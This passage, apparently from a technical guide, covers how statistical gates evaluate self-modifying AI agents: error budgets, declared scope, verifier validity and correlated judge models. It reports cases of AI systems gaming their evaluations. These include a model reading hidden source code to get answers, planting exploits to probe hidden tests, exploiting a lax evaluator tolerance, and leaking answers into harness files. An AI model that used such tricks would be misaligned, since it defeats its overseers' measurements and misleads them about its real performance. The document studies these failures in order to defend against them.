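| 10 | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40 | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the problem is the paper's test, which is far from the best possible. An average of several betting fractions did even worse, finding the gain 1.7% of the time at the tenth attempt. But by the fortieth attempt, no test could find this gain more than 4% of the time. The paper also proves that if the strength of evidence per attempt has a fixed upper limit, such a gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even over infinitely many attempts. The result gives no useful estimate of when the last acceptance will happen. For 512 observations, its upper bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² times the budget.

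The most direct solution is to use more pairs in each test as α shrinks. The required number rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of 1/α. In the conservative formula, a five-point gain requires 13,100 pairs at the tenth attempt, 18,200 at the hundredth and 23,100 at the thousandth, which is roughly three times the number for a single test at 5%. The error budget leads to rejecting everything only when the number of test runs stays fixed or the remaining gains become too small to measure.

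Larger effects help more. An agent can screen its ideas on development tasks, combine those that look useful, and submit one candidate with a ten-point gain instead of five candidates with two-point gains. This uses one attempt instead of five, and the test needs about a twenty-fifth as many pairs. But a bundle can include a harmful edit along with four good ones, so the checks on protected cases matter more.

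Another option is to give up the lifetime guarantee and limit the chance of a false adoption within a window, for example to 5% in every 20 attempts. Each attempt then gets a fixed error allowance of 0.0025, and power stops falling. But over 50 such windows, each with an independent 5% chance of a false adoption, the chance of at least one is 92%. Restarting the budget is legitimate only if the operator states the guarantee for the window and not for the agent's life. It makes most sense when each window ends with a check that can undo earlier mistakes, such as a full review by people or a comparison with an old version.

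Finally, a gate can use *alpha-investing*, a family of methods in which every test uses up some of the error budget and every success restores some. An agent that regularly produces real improvements can therefore continue indefinitely. The benchmark policy of Feng and colleagues, which relaxes later tests after a proven improvement, follows a similar principle. These methods usually control the share of adoptions that are false, not the chance of any false adoption. At a share of 5%, an agent that adopts 200 changes would adopt about ten false ones. Because the share treats all errors as equally serious, an agent could also build up its budget with easy, harmless edits and then use it on a risky one.

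For the refund agent, separate budgets would be sensible. Edits to wording can use an earned-back or windowed budget, since a useless edit does little harm and the operator can remove it later. Edits that affect who receives money should have their own lifetime budget, with fewer attempts and larger tests. The operator has to define the two categories and set the split before testing begins, and the budgets together must not exceed the total risk the shop has agreed to accept.

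## Declared scope: the model, tools and tasks for which the evidence holds

A change that passes a well-designed gate has beaten the incumbent under particular conditions. If the operator later runs the change with another model, or on other work, the test result may no longer apply. The *declared scope* states where the operator claims that the evidence holds. It has four parts:

- the object adopted, such as one exact text or one set of weights
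- the model and its version, with its settings
- the tools the agent can call and the permissions it has when calling them
- the task domain, including roughly how common each type of task is

The declared scope is the set of future runs that a result covers, while a named baseline records only the conditions of one comparison. In the Self-Harness experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the model, tools, compute budget, test environment and evaluator fixed while the harness changed. Their gains therefore support a scope limited to those conditions, and a wider scope needs more evidence.

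The word "scope" can also refer to an agent's permissions, which limit what it may do (a later section covers permission given in advance). These permissions can easily cover cases that the tests did not. If the refund agent may pay out up to $200 but every test order was under $50, the agent may apply an edit to its refund rules to larger refunds even though the edit was never tested on them.

### One version, or the procedure that produced it

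In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu and colleagues distinguish between certifying a *checkpoint* (a model's weights saved at one moment) and certifying the training procedure that produced it. Suppose a system trains a new checkpoint with a lower learning rate and measures higher accuracy. It could adopt the checkpoint, or it could adopt the lower learning rate for all future training, and these decisions need different evidence.

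An observation about the checkpoint is a pair of scores, the candidate's and the incumbent's, on one newly drawn test example. An observation about the procedure is a pair of scores from a fresh training run of each procedure, with the data and scoring rules held fixed. Testing one checkpoint on 25,000 images therefore gives 25,000 observations about that checkpoint but only one about the learning rate used to train it. A certificate for the procedure covers its average result, so any single run may still produce a bad checkpoint.

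The same distinction applies to harnesses. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) had an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite a 49-line harness over five rounds, and ran this process three times. The final harnesses averaged 60.71, 60.99 and 60.23 on held-out tasks from five benchmarks, each more than 4.5 points above the starting harness. These results are direct and encouraging evidence about the procedure, but they are only three observations. When the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna followed the same procedure, its final harness scored below the starting one, so a procedure also needs a declared scope.

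### Moving a change to another model

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the model that writes a change from the model that uses it. Seven models wrote changes and six solved tasks, on three benchmarks. The best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and which model solved the tasks mattered far more. The table shows each model's gain on SWE-bench Verified with the best of three writers, and how often it used stored skills on SkillsBench, a set of tasks from varied fields.

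| Model using the change | SWE-bench Verified: initial score | Gain in points | SkillsBench: runs that loaded a skill | Loaded runs that followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

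The strongest models had less room to improve. The weakest often failed to load a skill, or loaded it and then stopped following it. For example, Qwen3-32B sometimes put its request to load a skill inside a longer action, so the environment did not recognise it. A sound skill can therefore have no effect when a particular model uses it.

The pattern also depended on the benchmark. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-235B gained 1.1 points and Haiku 15.1, roughly the reverse of their results on SWE-bench. Testing a change with two models on one benchmark, but with only one of them on another, would therefore not show how the other model does on that second benchmark.

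Each model in this study used a harness developed from its own runs, so the study doesn't show how a finished harness performs with a different model. Other experiments tested this, and most report gains. *HarnessCompass* (2026) moved a harness from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose success rate on held-out tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. *MemoHarness* (2026) moved one from GPT-5.3-Codex to six other models, all of which improved on Terminal-Bench, by 3.8 to 23.3 points. *SelfSearch* moved agents between GPT and DeepSeek models in both directions and found gains of 1.6 to 4.2 points, which are within the usual variation between runs.

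Two other experiments are less favourable. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) swapped harnesses between a GLM model and GPT-5.4. The harness evolved with GLM raised GLM's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The one evolved with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3. With 55 test tasks, each difference amounts to two to four tasks, so any one of them could be due to chance. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) moved ten harnesses to a new model and found an average effect close to zero. Corrections for common tool-use mistakes carried over, but workarounds for one model's quirks did not.

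The swap in *SEAGym* used the method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which reported gains on every other model in its transfer test. The results may differ because that test reran the harness on Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark on which it had evolved, so the other models may have benefited from the harness's fit to those tasks. A transfer test should therefore use tasks that played no part in developing the change.

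Even consistent results are weak evidence about untested models. If the six models in *MemoHarness* were a random sample of all models, and every measured gain were real, six successes out of six would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure on up to 39% of models (since 0.61⁶ is about 0.05). Evidence of this kind justifies a scope that lists the tested models, but not a scope of "any model".

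### Other tools and surrounding programs

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the program around a model while keeping the model the same. Veritas is a harness that writes verifiers for agent tasks. It adds to an ordinary coding agent a statement of what evidence the verifier will see, a library of domain rules and a short list of writing principles. The researchers measured how well the verifiers agreed with official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and counted a missing verdict as wrong.

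With the same three additions, unchanged, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code improved in five of eight agent-benchmark combinations across four benchmarks and got slightly worse in three, by up to 0.050. Two identical runs could differ by 0.083, so several of these changes may be noise. Claude Code's rise from 0.238 to 0.586 on Terminal-Bench, the largest gain, was clearly real. It happened largely because Claude Code now delivered verifiers where it had previously delivered none. An addition that fixes this problem can do little for an agent that already delivers verifiers.

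A change in a single tool can matter just as much. Suppose the refund agent's order search lists the newest order first, and the agent's instruction is to start with the first result. If an update reverses the sorting, the agent will start with the customer's oldest purchase, and the test result will no longer apply even though the instruction is the same.

### Other task domains

Evidence from one domain can mislead in another. *Agentic Harness Engineering* tested changes that two rival methods, ACE and TF-GRPO, had learned on Terminal-Bench 2 by applying them to SWE-bench Verified. Both scored below the starting harness and used 11% to 29% more tokens, probably because advice from terminal tasks stayed in the prompt for every model call, adding length without helping.

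*Harmony Harness* (2026) avoids some of this by storing general and benchmark-specific changes separately and loading only the general part on a new benchmark. When a harness evolved on one of two secure-programming benchmarks was run on the other, it raised the score from 42.9 to 57.1 in one direction and from 46.7 to 70.0 in the other. Meta-Harness, which lacks this separation, lowered the scores to 39.3 and 36.7. On a third benchmark, with 357 short programming tasks, the separated harness improved results in all five languages, including two absent from the benchmark it evolved on. This is good evidence for dividing an artifact by scope, although other differences between the methods may also have contributed to the results.

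A gain can also carry over to new conditions but differ in size. *IRTIQA* (2026) took agents that had evolved in English and tested them on tasks translated into Urdu and on tasks that mixed the two languages. With a method called AgentEvolver, the share of goals completed on AppWorld rose from 2.4% to 35.7% in English, from 0% to 20.2% in Urdu and from 0.6% to 24.4% in the mixed version. Testing only in English would have correctly shown an improvement for Urdu speakers but overstated its size.

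Averages over several domains can hide an even larger difference. The harness that GPT-5.6 Sol evolved in Xu's first run scored an average of about 12.5 points above the starting harness on five new benchmarks. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, while scores on the other four benchmarks stayed close to those of the starting harness. If those four scores had not changed at all, the BrowseComp-Plus score would have risen by more than 60 points. The evidence supports a broad claim that the harness did little harm, but it supports a claim of improvement only for tasks like those in BrowseComp-Plus.

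### Adopting a change only where it passed

Veritas is a rare example of a loop that limited where some of its edits applied. It ran 32 rounds of edits on four benchmarks and kept four edits. Two of them, from rounds 3 and 4, added writing principles that apply everywhere. The other two, from rounds 15 and 25, changed how the harness delivers its verifiers, and the loop adopted one only on MCP-Atlas and the other only on DeepSWE.

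The acceptance rule changed during the experiment. In rounds 1 to 11, an edit had to raise average agreement across the benchmarks, cause no loss on any benchmark and pass the regression checks, but there was no significance test or second run. In rounds 12 to 25, the loop could adopt an edit for one benchmark if the change there exceeded that benchmark's usual noise and a confirmation run supported it. The rule for the last seven rounds, which no edit passed, required a statistically significant gain on a benchmark, an improvement in a confirmation run and a significant gain across the two runs combined.

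The edits with the widest scope therefore passed the weakest test. They should have faced a stricter one, because a mistake in a general principle affects every task. Restricting the other two to the benchmark where they had passed was sensible. But the researchers themselves designed most of the edits made after round 11, and neither of the two restricted edits got a separate test on held-out tasks, so the example illustrates how to limit adoption but is weak evidence that limiting it works.

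Choosing the scope after seeing the results raises the risk of a false adoption, just as testing many candidates does. A gate that tests an edit on four benchmarks and adopts the edit wherever it passes should either use one benchmark chosen in advance or divide its error allowance among the four.

### What ends the validity of the evidence

Wu and colleagues state that the premises of their certificate need to be rechecked if the score, the distribution of test examples or the system's state changes outside the tested transition. So for an agent, the evidence may no longer hold after a change to the model version, a tool or the mix of tasks.

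The mix of tasks is easy to overlook because no component of the system has changed. Suppose the refund agent has repaired its edit, so that it now asks which order the customer means and applies the 30-day limit. The new version raises the success rate by 30 points on requests with a mistyped order number but lowers it by 2.5 points on all other requests, where the longer instruction sometimes distracts the model. If a fifth of customers mistype their number, the overall gain is

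0.20 × 30 − 0.80 × 2.5 = 4 points.

The shop then adds a page where customers click on their order instead of typing its number, and mistyped numbers fall to 5% of requests. The same edit now produces

0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 2.5 = −0.9 points.

The edit helps only while mistyped numbers make up more than 7.7% of requests. The shop can measure this share without testing the agent, so the declaration should include a minimum for it.

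When the evidence for an adopted version expires, the gate needs to rerun the tests on both that version and the previous one. The adopted version has not necessarily become harmful, and restoring the previous version isn't automatically safer, because nobody has tested it under the new conditions either. After a tool change, the tests should include tasks that don't use the tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools and a new description can alter its behaviour on those tasks too.

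### Approving updates while the data shift

The statistical gates described earlier treat future tasks as draws from the same population as the test tasks. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) relaxes this assumption for medical software. In each time period, the developer may add a new version to a pool, and an automatic rule sets how much to rely on each version. A new batch of patients then arrives, with the correct answer known for every patient. The system can also *abstain*, or make no prediction, which incurs a fixed loss δ on a scale where the worst prediction has a loss of 1.

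The patient population may change from one period to the next, as long as each version's average loss on current patients stays within V of its average loss over the last w periods, for every w up to some window length W. The changes can otherwise follow any pattern, including one caused by the software itself, for example when doctors come to trust its predictions and treat patients differently.

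Feng's method, called L2A for "learning to approve", does not commit to one approval strategy. It considers a whole family of them, which differ in how readily they trust new versions and how strongly they assume that past performance predicts future performance. A strategy may use a version only if an upper confidence bound on its loss stays below the cost of abstaining plus a margin. L2A gives more weight to the strategies that have had lower losses so far. Feng proves that its expected loss, averaged over all periods, is at most

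δ + ε,

where ε is a non-inferiority margin chosen in advance. Earlier methods for shifting data guaranteed only that the system would do nearly as well as the best sequence of available versions, which is little comfort if all the versions are bad. In simulations and on real data, L2A abstained more often when performance kept dropping and approved good updates quickly when the data were stable.

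For the refund agent, abstaining would mean passing a case to staff. If this counts as a loss of 0.30 and ε is 0.05, the average loss stays below 0.35. The limit applies only to the average, since eleven months at 0.30 and one at 0.90 also average 0.35. Such a jump is possible only if V is large, and a new language model could well cause one, because it can change the performance of every version at once. The method also requires correct answers for a fresh sample in every period, which an online shop would probably have to get from staff. L2A can average the predictions of several versions, but an agent can't send a customer the average of two refunds, so it would have to assign each request to one version at random.

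The option to abstain seems the most useful part for agents. When the evidence for an edit has expired, the agent can hand the affected cases to staff, if they have time, until new results arrive. It does not have to choose between two untested versions.

### A declaration for the refund agent

A scope declaration for the repaired edit could look like this:

| Part | Declared scope | What ends it |
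|---|---|---|
| Object | The exact text of the refund instruction, version 15 | Any change to the text |
| Model | One dated version from the provider, with a fixed reasoning setting | A new version or setting |
| Tools and permissions | An order search that matches e-mail addresses exactly and lists the newest order first; refunds up to $50 | Different search behaviour or a higher limit |
| Task domain | Refund requests in English for goods the shop itself sold, with mistyped numbers in 10% to 30% of requests | Another language or seller, or a share outside this range |

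The declared scope should also have an end date, such as 90 days after the test, because some changes to the model, tools or tasks will go unnoticed. A program should check the scope and end date before it loads the edit. Otherwise the agent may use the edit outside its scope without anyone deciding that it should.

The most difficult change to notice is a silent model update, where the provider alters the model without changing its name. Comparing new outputs with stored ones word for word doesn't help, since outputs vary even when the model is the same. The shop could rerun a fixed set of tasks every week, but it must run them with and without the edit and compare the two scores. A better model might raise both scores and still do worse with the edit than without it.

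A small test will usually miss such a reversal. Suppose the edit's effect changes from +4 points to −4, and the two versions get different results on 32% of tasks, as in the earlier example with 18 repairs and 14 losses. A paired test on 100 tasks at a 5% significance level would detect the loss only about one time in six. Using a model version that the provider promises not to change, or running a model with downloadable weights, is much more reliable than detecting the change afterwards. If neither is possible, the end date should be early and the operator should treat the evidence as weaker from the start.

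Some requests fall only partly within the declared scope. A customer might return a bundle in which the shop sold one item and an outside seller sold the other. The declaration covers only the shop's item, but the customer has made one request for one refund. The safest default is to treat a request as outside the scope unless the order record shows that every item belongs inside it. The rule that sorts requests must use information available before the agent starts, so "simple cases" would be a useless definition. The gate should also test this rule together with the edit. If developers pick clear-cut test cases by hand but the live rule lets through unclear ones, the test will overstate how well the edited agent performs.

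A third difficulty is that the edit may be in a skill file that other agents also read, so adopting it changes those agents too. Suppose the shop's address-change agent uses the same file to identify customers. Once it can find an account from an e-mail address alone, it might change the delivery address on a stranger's account. The refund tests could not have revealed this, because none of them involved changing an address. The shop can give the refund agent its own copy of the file, or move the new paragraph into a separate file that only the refund agent loads, much as Harmony Harness does. If it wants all the agents to use the edit, it has to test each of them.

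### Narrow or broad scope

A narrow scope needs less evidence. Zhou's method keeps a separate harness for each family of tasks. Zhou reports success rates of 0.98 and 1.00 on unseen tasks from two families of puzzle games, but no improvement on the much harder game NetHack. With separate harnesses, the operator can adopt only the successful ones, but each harness needs its own tests and expiry date. A result for a single model version no longer applies once the provider withdraws that version, perhaps within months. If the result holds for three models, the operator can switch between them.

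A broad scope needs evidence from each part. Suppose four agents share a skill file, and the gate adopts an edit to it for all of them only if each agent passes a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. The gate doesn't need to divide the 5% among the tests, because if the edit harms one agent beyond the margin, it can be adopted only if that agent's test passes by mistake, which has a probability of at most 5%. But good edits fail more often. If a harmless edit has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. Raising this to 80% requires about 1.7 times as many tasks per test, so the four tests together need nearly seven times as many tasks as a test for one agent with the same 80% chance of passing.

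An operator can also keep the scope narrow and repeat the improvement process when the evidence no longer holds. *Evo-Bench* (2026) ran the same process for different task-solving models and obtained gains with each. The overall score rose from 13.9 to 27.9 or 29.2 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, depending on which model wrote the changes, and from 38.0 to 48.4 with GLM-5.2. These results suggest that an improvement process can remain useful for longer than any harness it produces. But a process with good average results can still produce a harness that lowers the score, and GPT-5.6 Luna's harness did score below its starting point. Every new harness therefore still has to pass the gate.

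## When the verifier's verdict can be trusted

The calculations so far have taken the verdict on each run as correct. If the verdicts are wrong, a gate can use the right baseline, enough tasks and a strict error budget and still adopt a harmful change. A verifier has to meet three demands:

- *Validity*: it measures the outcome the operator cares about.
- *Low error*: it rarely departs from its own criterion, whether or not that criterion is a good one.
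- *Protection*: the agent under test cannot change the verdict except by changing how it does the task.

Each of the following verifiers for the refund agent meets two of the demands and fails the third.

| Verifier | What it does well | What it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A program that passes every conversation ending in a refund | It reads the payment log without mistakes, and the agent cannot edit it | Validity: a refund to the wrong customer also passes |
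| A judge model on a separate server that decides whether the right customer got the right amount | It addresses the right question, and the agent cannot edit it | Low error: it misjudges one conversation in five |
| A script that compares each payment with the correct amount, stored in a folder the agent can edit | It checks the right thing and makes no mistakes | Protection: the agent can rewrite the script |

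Repeating the verdict can reduce random error, but it doesn't make the verdict more valid. The first program would approve the same wrong refund every time it ran.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Several of the experiments described earlier used SWE-bench Verified. Three software engineers checked each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of cases. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required a particular implementation detail, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention.

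One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another problem, the description covers one bug, but the tests check fixes for three.

OpenAI chose 138 problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

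A test that every version fails does limited harm to a gate, since it affects the incumbent and the candidate equally. A flawed test is more dangerous when an edit changes the agent's chance of passing it. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included that parameter because it remembered it from the software's release notes. An edit telling the agent to recall how later versions of a project solved the problem could therefore raise its score without making it better at repairing unfamiliar software.

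OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to the website NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks too.

Sometimes the uncertainty is about what should count as success. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The result depends heavily on how the evaluator scores those runs:

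| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, which also seems right for a gate. Leaving out the cheating runs rewards an agent that cheats on tasks it would otherwise fail, because those failures disappear from the record.

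The gate needs this rule in place before testing starts. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and a self-modifying agent edits its own prompts, among other things. A candidate and the incumbent could therefore differ mainly in how often they cheat.

### How verdict errors affect a gate

Suppose a verifier passes a good run with probability s and a bad run with probability f. If p is the agent's true success rate, the measured rate is

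f + (s − f)·p.

If s and f are the same for both versions, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by s − f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true gain of five points is measured as four, and the conservative formula from earlier then requires about 1.6 times as many test pairs. These errors slow the gate down but do not favour bad changes.

Errors that favour one version are much more dangerous. Suppose an edit makes the refund agent end every conversation with a confident statement that it followed the shop's policy, and this leads the judge model to pass 20% of bad runs instead of 10%. The true success rate stays at 70%, but the measured rate rises from 66% to 69%. More test runs would make the gate more likely to adopt this useless edit, because an error budget limits only mistakes due to chance, and this one is systematic.

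Tayebati and colleagues found a one-sided error in the judges of their Self-Healing Harness. The harness gives the agent extra tools for reading notices and stored rules. These tools change nothing in the task, but during development on AppWorld the judges treated their use as a mistake. In a sample of the judges' written explanations, 14% blamed these calls, and 31 scores were wrongly zero. After the researchers told the judges to treat the tools as neutral, only 0.17% of 4,800 sampled explanations blamed them, and one score was wrongly zero.

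That corrects one known error, but the judges' other errors remain unmeasured. The judges may now miss real misuse of the tools, even though they assign false blame less often.

The harness checks low scores a second time, which limits the effect of such errors, and the reported results come from the benchmarks' own tests, not the judges. But the gate still relies on judge scores, so a judge biased against the extra tools could make the gate reject a useful rule, such as one that tells the agent to consult its stored rules more often.

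*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports that agents damage correct work when falsely accused of a mistake, and that the same model may act on an accusation under one harness but not under another. The Self-Healing Harness shows the agent signs of decline even when the second check hasn't confirmed them, so a wrong verdict could prompt an unnecessary repair. Letting a verifier abstain when it cannot tell would be safer. The harness already allows abstention for direct measures of success, which may not be available until a task is finished.

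### Keeping the measurement out of the agent's reach

Self-modifying agents have sometimes raised their scores by defeating the measurement instead of doing the task better. At least four things should therefore lie outside what the agent can write:

- the evaluator, because a looser check would pass the same work
- the test data, because removing hard cases would raise the score
- the gate, because a wider margin would admit a worse candidate
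- the error budget, because resetting the attempt counter would make later tests too lenient

A statistical certificate is valid only if performance is the only way a candidate can affect its score. If the candidate can edit any part of the verifier, the stated probability of a false adoption no longer holds.

Tayebati and colleagues keep the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases and the record of adopted rules outside the agent's reach. They assume that the agent will not try to get around these restrictions, and removing write access would not stop an agent that tried. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and it only needed to read the code to do so. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The gate should therefore keep answers where the agent cannot read them and run submitted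 code separately from the tests.

Judge models have a similar weakness because they read text the agent wrote, which may persuade them or contain instructions to them. The refund agent's judge should get the payment record directly from the payment service, not from the agent's summary.

Rejecting every candidate caught cheating is sensible, but over many rounds it also selects for cheating that the gate misses. METR similarly worries that fewer visible signs of misbehaviour in a future model could mean that the model has learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore weak evidence that cheating has become rarer.

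*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes HASE, a system in which one model solves tasks and can also edit selected parts of its harness. Edits to guidance, such as prompts and memory, must improve results on validation tasks. To protect the measurement, HASE considers edits to the local evaluator only when the local score conflicts with the score from an outside evaluator that the model cannot edit. It stores each conflict as a test case and accepts an evaluator edit only if the edit resolves more of these conflicts without breaking cases that the evaluator already judged correctly.

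*HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to keep training answers out of the harness. The system gives the agent the answers to its training tasks so that it can produce reference solutions. A separate agent compares these with failed attempts to find the first wrong step and then writes edits, but it could also copy the answers into a prompt or skill file. A gate agent therefore rates each edited file from 0 to 1 for leaked questions and answers, and rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8. It also rejects files with more than five new worked examples. On Huawei's in-house questions about telecommunications networks, accuracy was 86.9% with these checks and 80.1% without them. This suggests that the checks help on unseen questions, but the comparison covers one model on one dataset and removed both checks together, so it doesn't isolate the effect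 of leak detection.

HASE's rule is stronger where it applies because it relies on an outside score, while HarnessEvolve's leak check relies on a model's judgement. HarnessEvolve also returns rejected edits with the reason and allows up to three revisions, so an agent could rephrase a leaked answer until the model misses it. But HASE's rule would not catch a leaked answer, because a memorised answer gets the same score from both evaluators. If an agent can see test answers and propose changes to its evaluator, the gate needs both checks.

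### Why two judges count for less than two

An operator who does not fully trust one judge might add a second and require both to approve. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 10% of bad refunds. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1% of bad refunds. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p),

where p is each judge's error rate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. The average was 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. With that correlation, both judges would approve

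0.01 + 0.56 × 0.09 = 0.06,

or 6% of bad refunds. Out of 1,000 bad refunds, the first judge lets 100 through. An independent second judge would stop 90 of these, but this one stops only about 40.

For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ).

Two judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 1.28 independent judges, and the three in the experiment count as 1.41. These figures measure how much averaging the judges' votes reduces random variation, but they don't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

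Two judges built on one model share most of their training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are identical, the correlation between those errors (ρ) is 1 and the second judge adds nothing. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The correlation between their errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

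Using judges from different model families does not guarantee that their errors are independent. On RewardBench, judges from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than judges from different families, though they shared more on another dataset. The operator therefore has to measure shared errors on cases with known answers.

Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judged the logical relationship between two sentences, using items with labels from 100 people each. The nine judges were worth about two independent ones. On the main dataset, their unanimous verdicts were correct 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been correct 99.99% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, and more sophisticated ways of combining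 votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Kohli counts disagreement with the human majority as an error, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

A gate also must not count verdicts from extra judges as extra test runs. Ten verdicts on each of 100 tasks are still evidence about only 100 tasks. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference was significant when the test treated every verdict as a separate observation but not when it counted each task once.

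Choosing judges only for their independence can make the verdict less accurate. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the larger panel's majority vote was correct 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. For the refund agent, a payment record would probably be a better second check than another language model, because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reasons as the first check.

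### When the proposed change is to the verifier

Suppose the refund agent's judge sometimes approves payments to strangers, and the agent proposes a new judge prompt. A higher agent score under the new prompt is no evidence that the prompt is better, since a more lenient judge would also raise the score. The old judge's verdicts can't show whether the new prompt is better either, because they are themselves in dispute. The evidence must come from a source that neither the agent nor either version of the judge controls.

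In an experiment in HASE, a model had to place circles in a square without overlaps. The initial local evaluator did not check whether circles overlapped or went outside the square, and the model exploited this, scoring 35.46 with the local evaluator and 0 with the outside one. The first accepted repair added both checks, and the local and outside scores then agreed at 2.607. A later solution exploited the repaired check's overlap tolerance, which was 10⁻⁸ instead of the specified 10⁻¹². A second repair corrected the tolerance, and the final valid score was 2.636, matching the best known result.

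The first repair resolved the conflict that had prompted it but left a flaw. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator that agrees on observed cases may still be wrong about future solutions. Their outside evaluator can also check the geometry exactly, whereas the shop would have to rely on staff decisions, complaints and disputed payments, which can be late, incomplete or wrong.

To justify the new judge prompt, the shop could freeze both versions and run them on newly drawn conversations. Staff who do not know which version gave which verdict would decide the cases where the two disagree. Under the paired test described earlier, with a significance level of 0.025, the new version would have to be right in at least 18 of 25 disagreements. Staff should also check a sample of cases where both versions agree, because both may be wrong.

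The shop should set a limit on wrong approvals, separate from total accuracy, because wrong approvals send out money while wrong rejections mostly delay improvements. It can test the new judge on deliberately wrong refunds, including every exploit it knows about. If the judge catches all 60 in a representative sample, the shop can be 95% confident that the judge misses fewer than about 5% of wrong refunds of those kinds. The test does not cover kinds of fraud that nobody thought to include.

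The agent may write the verifier's new prompt, as the model in HASE writes evaluator repairs, but it must not choose or label the test cases. The gate should adopt the verifier change separately from other changes and then score the incumbent again, because the old verifier's scores are no longer a valid baseline. Changes adopted earlier because of verdicts now known to be wrong also need retesting.

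Without outside evidence, the gate should leave the verifier unchanged. Luo and colleagues do this in their financial backtesting experiment, where they consider the evaluator too complex or risky to repair automatically.

### Harm outside the score

A verifier that judges refunds accurately can still miss harm an edit does elsewhere. Tayebati and colleagues note that their gate cannot detect harm outside its metrics. This gap becomes more serious when edits are selected repeatedly. If the gate scores completed requests but not proper refusals, an edit that makes the agent refuse less often may look like an improvement.

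This can happen without an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 works, cites findings that experience from harmless tasks can make agents less safe, both on the web and in embodied settings, where an agent acts through a physical or simulated body. According to the survey, this happens because information that is harmless in its original context can become unsafe when the agent reuses it more widely or gives it more authority. For example, the refund agent might store a note that quick refunds prevent complaints, then apply it to a suspicious claim. These findings make safety loss a real concern, but they do not establish how common it is in ordinary use.

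The gate should test every candidate on requests that the agent must refuse and on data that it must not reveal, even if the edit seems unrelated to safety. Each type of harm needs its own limit so that a candidate cannot make up for a privacy breach by completing more refunds. Some tests should run over several sessions, because Chen and colleagues warn that unsafe influence can stay dormant and reappear later.

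Testing alone becomes impractical when the harm is rare but serious. The shop needs about 300 test runs with no wrongful payments to be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than 1% of relevant cases. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000. A more reliable safeguard would be a payment service that refuses refunds to any account other than the one used for the purchase, with that restriction kept where the agent cannot edit it.

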